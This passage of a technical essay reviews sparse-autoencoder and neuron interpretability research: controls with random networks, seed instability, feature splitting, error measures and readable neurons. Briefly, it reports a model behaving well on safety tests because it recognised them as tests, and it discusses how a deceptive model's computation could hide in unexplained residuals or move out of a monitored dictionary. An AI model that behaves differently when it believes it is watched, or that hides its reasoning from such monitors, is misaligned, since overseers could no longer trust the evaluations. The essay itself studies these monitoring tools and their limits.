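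Some measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activations spread across tokens, using the entropy −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the entry's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is zero for an entry that responds to only one token. In the trained networks it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random networks it stayed low, which means most of their entries responded to only one or a few tokens.

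Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Some of the resulting entries responded to single tokens. Others, which they could not interpret, responded to arbitrary-looking parts of computer code or mathematical text. This fits with Heap and colleagues' finding of a clearer gap in label scores for small models. Heap and colleagues also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders recovered the structure of chess games much better from trained transformers than from random ones. That may be because useful chess concepts, unlike words, are not already laid out sparsely in the input.

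Trained and random networks differ most clearly in how steering affects their output. A random network writes gibberish, so steering it could not produce a plausible error message for a program that has no error. Heap and colleagues criticize average label scores, and they seem to be right on that point. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

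### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. A second also trained the directions, but kept each one's overlap with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. A third fixed the encoder's weights instead. They compared these versions with ordinary sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One test measured how much of the variation in the activations each autoencoder explained. Another used the autoencoder's features to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

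| Dictionary | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of autoencoder. Labels for the dictionaries kept near random values also scored nearly as well (0.88) as labels for the trained ones (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the standard tests do not prove that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

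The second row is less damaging than it looks. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with some other direction. Two random directions in a model of this width overlap by only about 0.02, so a direction with an overlap of 0.6 could have learned a great deal. The directions that stayed fixed are a cleaner control, and those dictionaries did clearly worse on both tests in the table. On a third test, which used the best single entry to predict things such as a text's topic or language, the fixed and trained directions both reached 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, some will match a given topic by luck.

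Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. A top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs explained about two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. When some features were far rarer than others, as in real text, the top-k design found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. So a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well and still have the wrong directions. However, these activations were probably more crowded than a language model's. The √(k/d) estimate of interference is about 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma 2 2B.

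### An oddity that came from the model

At least one suspected artifact of sparse autoencoders turned out to come from the model being studied. Most dictionaries contain some entries that are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens, even though the method is designed to produce sparse activations. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of these entries from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no such entries. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary entries did not have this effect, so something in the model's activations had produced the dense entries.

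Some of these entries track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence or paragraph, which is relevant everywhere. Others come in opposite pairs whose meaning changes between documents. In one document, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering with such an entry pushed the model towards whatever the entry had marked in that document. For the clearest pairs, a language model acting as judge rated the match between the steered text and examples from the same document as unclear in only 2% to 5% of cases, compared with 53% to 80% for examples from other documents.

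Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses these directions somewhat like a computer register, to store the current topic, though they can't rule out some general meaning that nobody has recognised. The usual labelling procedure requires one meaning that holds across all texts, so it would mark these directions as unreadable.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Because an autoencoder starts from random weights, two runs on the same model and data can produce different entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how often this happens in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by pairing the entries of two dictionaries and counting a pair as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder directions overlapped by at least 0.7. The share was 42% for a small Pythia model with dictionaries of about 33,000 entries, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with dictionaries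 of 131,000. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared entries had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words and pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. So a single run misses readable entries that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than the list of features the model actually uses.

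Autoencoders that penalise total activation strength agreed more from run to run than top-k autoencoders did. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that runs shared more than 90% of their entries. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew, which is unfortunate because larger models presumably need larger dictionaries.

Two training runs can produce completely different directions that still describe the same part of a model's activations. Suppose that part fills a plane evenly. One run might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would count as shared, even though both sets cover the same plane. This could easily happen with circular features such as the days of the week.

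Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted how often each entry of one dictionary reappeared in the others. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of them. Most entries reappeared nearly every time, but a smaller group almost never did. Entries in this group were individually unpredictable, but together they occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run.

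The unstable entries also mattered less. Deleting stable entries damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39% of their labels used the word "substring", compared with 11% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most, and retrained briefly. The resulting dictionary was more stable and rebuilt the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

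This is a good answer for the entries with the largest effects. It is less helpful to someone looking for a rare danger, because rare entries tend to differ from run to run, and an entry with a small average effect can still matter in some cases. The 75% also comes from a modest dictionary for a small, old model, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions, so it does not directly contradict the 30% for Llama 3 8B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as an example of an explanation that is stable at one level and unstable at a more detailed one. If so, the region of activation space would be a better unit of explanation than the single entry.

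### Splitting and merging

A dictionary's contents also depend on how many entries the researchers allow. In the one-layer model, the 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three, and larger ones had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 entries, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The digit entry made the model less likely to predict another digit, because the tokenizer usually merges adjacent digits into one token. The third entry responded to strings that decode into ordinary text, a pattern the team did not see at first. The team had not expected a one-layer model to distinguish those strings from other base64.

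For Claude 3 Sonnet, a single entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contained concepts missing from smaller ones, such as a group of entries about earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own entry only if the dictionary has about a billion entries in use. Their largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

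Bricken and colleagues guessed that there is an ideal set of very specific features, arranged in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one entry. If so, the choice of dictionary size matters little, because dictionaries of different sizes can accurately describe the same features at different levels of detail. The San Francisco example fits this account well. But when they moved to a larger dictionary, they saw entries merge as well as split, so the pattern was not a simple tree.

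Leask and colleagues (2025) argued against the idea of an ideal set of features. According to a summary by Gerasimov and colleagues, they showed that features change with the size of the dictionary and can merge across dictionaries, so no dictionary provides the canonical units. Leask and colleagues also used a second autoencoder to break dictionary entries into smaller parts, which casts some doubt on the idea that larger dictionaries get closer to the basic units.

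The sparsity penalty can itself distort how an autoencoder divides activations into features. Paulo and Belrose describe a case in which a dictionary has one entry for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The penalty discourages activating both on "lion". The autoencoder can activate only the lion entry by building the "starts with L" direction into it, but then the general entry does not activate on "lion". The model itself need not make this exception, so someone who read the dictionary as a list of the model's concepts would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent "lion" as starting with L.

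### Known and unknown concepts

If dictionary entries were the model's own units, they should be good for detecting and controlling particular concepts. In 2025 several groups compared them with simpler methods, and the simpler methods mostly did better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that classifiers built on dictionary entries had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. On AxBench, a benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, simple methods, including prompting, steered models better than dictionary entries did. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also published negative results, and the company's interpretability team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team continued some of that work and later released Gemma Scope 2.

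Neel Nanda, who leads that team, reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the dictionaries performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate. When researchers did not know what was going on inside a model and wanted hypotheses, including unexpected ones, he says the dictionaries were "actually pretty great".

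This difference makes sense given how the methods work. Someone who trains a probe has labelled examples of the concept and can choose the direction that fits them best. An autoencoder's directions are trained to reconstruct activations in general, so the concept may be spread over several entries or mixed with other concepts, and anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct is lost. Nanda gives an example where the concept was known in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's safety tests partly because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic took the difference between activations for a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. This needed no dictionary, and it seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test.

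But someone had to think of test awareness before choosing those two prompts, and a probe can't detect a concept that nobody has thought to look for. A dictionary gives researchers a list of candidate concepts to check with a probe.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) supports this defence, with some reservations. It describes using dictionaries to investigate transcripts in which a model has behaved worryingly. The active entries often point to something more general, such as distress or awareness of being tested, and researchers can then use those entries to monitor other transcripts. It also calls the work unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of them about grammar or the particular words used.

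Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to reduce the clutter by averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. The most active entries in an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active entry in the one trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged entries as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. The ordinary entries were better for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, with 95% accuracy compared with 74%. Anthropic calls these results preliminary, and a judge's preference does not show that an entry explains what the model did.

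The work on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku is stronger evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary to find a mechanism and then confirmed it by intervention, even though the dictionary misrepresented the shape of the curve. Neither case includes a comparison with easier ways of getting ideas, such as having another model read the transcripts or the text, so it is hard to tell how often a dictionary reveals something people would otherwise have missed.

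## How much sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly. The difference between the real activation x and its reconstruction x̂ is called the unexplained residual, which is unrelated to the residual stream. Researchers can report the residual for the same dictionary as 0.04% or 33%, depending on how they measure it.

### Four measures

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

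FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over tokens. A dictionary that always returned the average would have an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would have an FVU of 0. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU. It measures how closely the rebuilt vectors match the real ones, but it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses that direction.

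Another measure is how much next-token loss rises when researchers replace one layer's activations x with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂. This counts only errors that change the model's predictions. But the rise is hard to interpret, because an increase of 0.1 matters much more for a very good model than for a poor one.

Many papers therefore convert the rise into "loss recovered", which compares it with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero:

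loss recovered = 1 − (L_dictionary − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model destroys everything the earlier layers computed, so L_zero is very large and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Shi and colleagues point out that some groups substitute the layer's average activation instead of zero, and that scores from the two methods are not comparable.

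The last measure is the equivalent loss of training compute. As training compute increases, a model's loss falls along a fairly predictable curve, L = L∞ + aC^(−b), where C is the compute and L∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes. Researchers can measure a model's loss with the dictionary inserted, then use this curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

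As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 0.3 is reducible and scales with compute C as C^(−0.15), and zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10. With a tenth of the compute, the reducible part would be 10^0.15 ≈ 1.41 times as large, or 0.42, so the loss would rise by about 0.12. A dictionary that caused the same rise would recover about 98.5% of the loss (1 − 0.12/(10 − 2)).

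| Share of training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 | 100% |
| One tenth | 2.12 | 98.5% |
| One hundredth | 2.30 | 96.3% |
| One thousandth | 2.55 | 93.2% |

Replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them could recover 93% of the loss and still leave the model no better than one trained with a thousandth of the compute.

The conversion depends heavily on the curve, which is often poorly known. If the reducible part of the loss were 0.6 instead of 0.3, a rise of 0.12 would be equivalent to using about 3.4 times less compute, rather than ten times less. "A tenth of the compute" also doesn't mean that the dictionary explains a tenth of the model. A model trained with a tenth of the compute has probably learned most of the same facts about ordinary text, and is more likely to lack the harder abilities, which are the ones that people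 worried about advanced AI most want to understand.

### What dictionaries achieve

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. By the zeroing measure, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the dictionary inserted at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires dictionaries at many layers, and their errors can accumulate.

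Gao and colleagues also found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error and gained less from enlarging them. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used the 10% figure to describe the problem. Its method narrows the gap in loss by adjusting the language model to suit its dictionary. This may be useful, but it makes the model easier to describe rather than explaining more of the original one.

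The most useful recent comparison is Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained dictionaries with 64 active entries per token on the middle layers of open models. The table shows five of them. In most of these models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance, so they also measured the error outside that direction.

| Model | Variance along one direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside that direction | Rise in loss |
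|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14% | 0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 26% | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 22% | 0.08 |

The dictionaries rank differently depending on the measure. The Qwen dictionary has the smallest total error, the largest error outside the main direction, and a middling effect on the loss.

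Comparing Pythia models gives a rough conversion from loss to compute, because they all trained on about the same amount of text. With the dictionary inserted, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.20. The intact Pythia-1.4B, with a fifth as many parameters, has a loss of 3.19 on the same text. So inserting the dictionary raises the loss of Pythia-6.9B about as much as a fivefold cut in training compute would. Delisle and Tan used small dictionaries, with about 16,000 entries in this case, and trained them on only five million tokens. A larger dictionary trained on more text would probably do better.

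### One direction with most of the variance

The dominant direction comes from a few tokens, often the first in a text, whose activations are far larger than all the others. Earlier work linked these "massive activations" to attention sinks, which are positions that attract attention largely regardless of what the text is about. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

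FVU ≈ (1 − w) × (FVU outside the direction)

For Qwen, 1 − w is about 0.0011, so a dictionary that leaves 33% of everything else unexplained has a total error of only 0.04%.

The same direction distorts the search for important entries. Researchers often rank entries by how much the loss rises when they delete each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 entries had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. Each run had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of entries. This complicates Gerasimov and colleagues' earlier finding that stable entries matter most. The problem applies mainly to the very top of the ranking and to dictionaries with no penalty on total activation strength.

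Delisle and Tan fixed much of this in Qwen by removing the direction before training and adding it back unchanged afterwards. The error outside the direction fell from 33% to 22%, and the increase in loss shrank by 44%. In the other models they tested, the error fell by less than 5%.

Some published dictionaries have the same problem. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically about twice the total error. For Qwen-Scope, it is about 99 times the total when the test includes every token, but nearly equal to the total when the test leaves out the most extreme 0.8% of activations. Alibaba's Qwen team also dropped extreme activations during training (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026), so the result without them is probably fairer.

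Large dictionaries also leave a good deal unexplained. According to Shi and colleagues, each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

### Dark matter

If the residual consisted only of features that the dictionary had no room for, a large enough dictionary should eliminate it. Gao and colleagues found that their measurements fitted a curve with a floor much better than one that fell to zero. With k active entries per token, their formula for GPT-4 puts the floor at

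e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085)

With 128 dictionary entries active at a time (k = 128), a sparse autoencoder would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained, even if the dictionary had unlimited entries. This estimate is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so it does not prove that no dictionary could do better.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) trained a linear map to predict the residual, the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, from the original activation. Across existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the residual. A linear probe for the residual's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variation in that length.

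Features missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would leave an error that is a linear function of the activation. Suppose an activation is s + u, where s contains the features in the dictionary and u contains the missing ones, in directions at right angles to s. If the autoencoder reconstructs s perfectly, the error is u, and a matrix that projects out s recovers it exactly. But if the autoencoder activates a wrong entry on some inputs, the error depends on a threshold, and no matrix can reproduce it fully.

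For the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curves give the following split for dictionaries with about 60 active entries. The last row extrapolates beyond their measurements.

| Entries in the dictionary | Total unexplained | Linearly predictable | Not linearly predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 1 million | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

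Enlarging the dictionary mainly reduces the linear part of the error. The nonlinear part stays roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models and shrinks somewhat in other layers. It also shrinks when more entries can be active at once. Larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The nonlinear part also differs modestly from the linear part in other ways. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part separately, the autoencoders left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part unexplained. Labels for the entries found in the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less accurate. So the nonlinear part seems to contain fewer ordinary features that a bigger dictionary could capture. But both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

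Shi and colleagues add that predictable error is not necessarily interpretable. A matrix can predict part of the residual without anyone knowing what it represents. The error called "nonlinear" here is also just whatever one particular linear fit missed.

### Content that is always there

Some of what a model represents is not sparse, such as the position in a sentence tracked by the entries described earlier. Sun and colleagues found that entries active on more than a tenth of all tokens also serve several other functions.

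Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, some of these entries raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Other dense entries track parts of speech. One pair seems to regulate how confident the model is. It lies partly in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, so it has little direct effect on which token the model predicts, but removing it changed how widely the model spread its probabilities. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the step that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, which suggests that the pair regulates confidence through that step.

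These entries are in the dictionary, so they are not part of the residual, but they show that models store real information densely. A method that allows only about 60 active entries per token is badly suited to representing such information. On tokens with massive activations, for example, Delisle and Tan found that a standard dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active entries on the dominant direction, leaving almost none for the rest.

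### What the residual might be

The residual has at least four plausible sources, which should behave differently. The table shows the pattern each would probably produce by itself.

| Source | As the dictionary grows | Linearly predictable? | A direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features not yet learned | Keeps falling | Mostly | Train much larger dictionaries |
| Dense structure | Levels off | Mostly | Add a part with no sparsity limit |
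| Curved structure | Falls | Mostly not | Allow planes and curves as entries |
| Fitting error | Varies | Varies | Train better on the same activations |

Rare features almost certainly account for some of what sparse autoencoders leave unexplained. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many London boroughs that the model could name. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that larger dictionaries for GPT-2 and a small Pythia model contained entirely new features, as well as versions of the old ones. The steady fall in the linear part of Gemma's residual fits this explanation.

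Dense structure could produce the floor. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain something like unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. Shi and colleagues report that in Gao's control experiment on random data, doubling the dictionary would cut the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for real GPT-2 activations. Over the range of dictionary sizes that are practical to test, such a slow decline would look much like a floor.

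Curved features are a less convincing cause of a permanent floor on the error, because adding dictionary entries should keep reducing the error they cause. If a dictionary covers a circle with eight evenly spaced directions and only the nearest is active at any point, it misses about 5% of the variance on average, and almost none of that error is linearly predictable. With 16 directions it misses about 1.3%, and if two neighbouring directions can be active together, it misses nothing.

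Curvature in a model's representations may hinder understanding more than reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges ages, temperatures and colours along curved shapes, and that moving its activations between points on these shapes changes its answers smoothly. Autoencoders split the shapes into overlapping fragments. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a curve accurately while giving researchers little sign that the curve exists, and none of the four measures would detect this.

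Fitting error is the hardest source of the residual to rule out. Engels and colleagues kept a dictionary's directions fixed but replaced its encoder with a search for the best entries to activate. This cut the total error by only 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor choices by the encoder are not the main cause. But the test could not show whether the directions were right. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data in which every feature was sparse and linear. Two of the designs left about a third of the variance unexplained and found almost none of the true features, although the dictionary had room for all of them. Bad directions alone can evidently leave a residual as large as those in real models. Avoidable error can be large in practice too, as Delisle and Tan showed when they improved the results for Qwen by changing the training.

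The unexplained error seems most likely to have a mixture of causes, with rare features making up much of the linear part. The nonlinear part, which stays roughly constant as autoencoders get larger, has no good explanation yet. To help narrow down the causes, researchers could train several kinds of dictionary on artificial activations with known amounts of dense and curved structure, and see which mixture reproduces the pattern in Gemma.

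### Whether an unexplained tenth could hide something dangerous

A sparse autoencoder can explain nine tenths of the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of what affects the model's output, because a small component can have a large effect. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split a model's activations for a concept into two components. One was built from directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words, and it held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this component for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other component, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5%. Conversely, at one site in another model, the direction with the most variance had almost no effect after the first token, yet 593 of a dictionary's entries represented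 it.

The problem is worse for rare features. Suppose a dangerous behaviour depends on a feature that is active on one token in a million, and losing that feature raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss would rise by 0.000005, which is about 16,000 times smaller than the smallest rise in Delisle and Tan's table. Dictionaries are also most likely to miss rare features.

An unexplained tenth could hide such a behaviour, but that does not make it likely. A model planning to deceive its developers would presumably need many ordinary concepts, such as who is watching and what they know, and a good dictionary would include some of these. Researchers can also measure the residual on each input and look more closely where it is unusually large. If they already have examples of what they are looking for, they can train a probe on the original activation instead. The residual is a much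 more serious obstacle to showing that a model contains nothing dangerous.

The risk could also grow if developers train models against their dictionaries. Alibaba's Qwen team already does this for a harmless purpose. To stop Qwen models switching languages mid-answer, *Qwen-Scope* adds a penalty during fine-tuning whenever dictionary entries for the unwanted language are active. Penalising entries for deception in the same way might remove the deception, or it might move the computation into directions that the dictionary does not cover.

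## Whether single neurons can be read directly

A neuron's activation is one of the numbers a network computes with, while a sparse autoencoder only approximates those numbers. If researchers could read neurons directly, they would not need an autoencoder or have to wonder what it had missed. For several years most of them thought this was hopeless in language models, because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the autumn of 2026, one of the people who had helped establish that view argued that it was wrong.

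### The discouraging measurements

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons. GPT-4 read passages together with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the label's score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who had started the project, recalled that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

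A readable neuron can still get a low score, because the description may be poor or the model making the predictions may have used a good description badly. The methods have since improved. Choi and colleagues worked on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. They generated 20 candidate descriptions of a neuron and kept the one that best helped a specially trained simulator predict the neuron's activations.

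A human rater did not do much better in 2023. When a member of Anthropic's team rated neurons from the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it. That model had only 512 neurons to handle all kinds of text, so the result may not hold for large models.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested whether scale makes single units easier to interpret, using more than 130,000 responses from human judges about 767 units in nine image models. Neither larger models nor larger datasets helped. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the latest ones seemed harder. This is evidence against Olah's forecast that concepts become crisper as models improve, at least if one looks for them in single units.

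### Circuits made of neurons

The first result to reopen the question came from Transluce, an AI research lab, in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to this difference, kept those that contributed most, and set all the others to their average activation.

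About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely. Setting only those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from dictionary entries were no smaller, although researchers had trained the dictionaries to be sparse.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. An MLP multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream, so each output coordinate mixes neurons together. Circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger. A better method of estimating contributions closed most of the remaining gap.

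To test whether a small circuit is also readable, Arora and colleagues examined how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps of reasoning. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatically generated descriptions. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

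The 23 neurons show that some neuron labels pass a causal test. They can't show how common such neurons are, because the team chose them for their labels. Steering one of the six groups did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in his October essay. He worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and now thinks they misread the evidence that made superposition the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

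In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that have since become standard, without changing its size or training data. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the retrained network. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger ones used several neurons.

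If lack of space forced networks to store unrelated things together, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons. They didn't, which is evidence against superposition as the cause of the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. But Cammarata's judgement that newer designs are easier to read conflicts with the human-judge study, in which newer models looked harder. That study compared whole published models using many judges who didn't know the field's theories, while Cammarata studied one family of models closely, with better tools and a theory of his own. His retraining is a cleaner test of what the architecture does, but the human-judge study is better evidence of whether other people would agree about the labels.

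Cammarata also reinterprets the car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Superposition requires later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, and he says none do. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second. The toy models still show that networks can learn superposition, but not that InceptionV1 did.

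Cammarata now thinks that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to the two, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Olah and colleagues had considered a shared property but rejected it after generating images to excite the neuron. A V shape that is part of neither a cat nor a car could test the two explanations. If it excites the neuron about as strongly as cats and cars do, Cammarata is right. If it barely excites the neuron, the V is only a feature that two unrelated kinds of picture happen to share.

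He attributes most of the remaining apparent confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning branches repeatedly during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history connects meanings that might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the final neuron.

### What counts as one job

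Cammarata's main estimate for language models concerns "poles" rather than whole neurons. In most recent models a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them, after passing the first through a nonlinear function:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

The first sum acts as a gate. If it is 4, SiLU gives 3.93, so a second sum of 2 makes the activation 7.9 and a second sum of −2 makes it −7.9. If the first sum is −4, the same second sums give activations of only about −0.14 and 0.14. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations, the neuron's two poles, push the stream in opposite directions.

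In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

These figures aren't comparable with the 1.7% from 2023 because the models, labelling tools and standards differ. The unit being counted also differs, since a neuron with a different function at each pole would count as two successes. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic audit also assigned it some unrelated functions, but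 closer inspection showed that it was often responding where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

That is a reasonable correction, but a person looking for a connection between two topics can nearly always find one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-imaging analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They argue that interpretability has the same problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives. A useful control for Cammarata's estimate would be to mix real pairs of "offshoots" with pairs taken from different neurons, and have people rate how closely each pair is related without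 knowing which kind it is. If they found the mismatched pairs related nearly as often, the 90% would be very weak evidence that real offshoots are related.

### Three tests on one model

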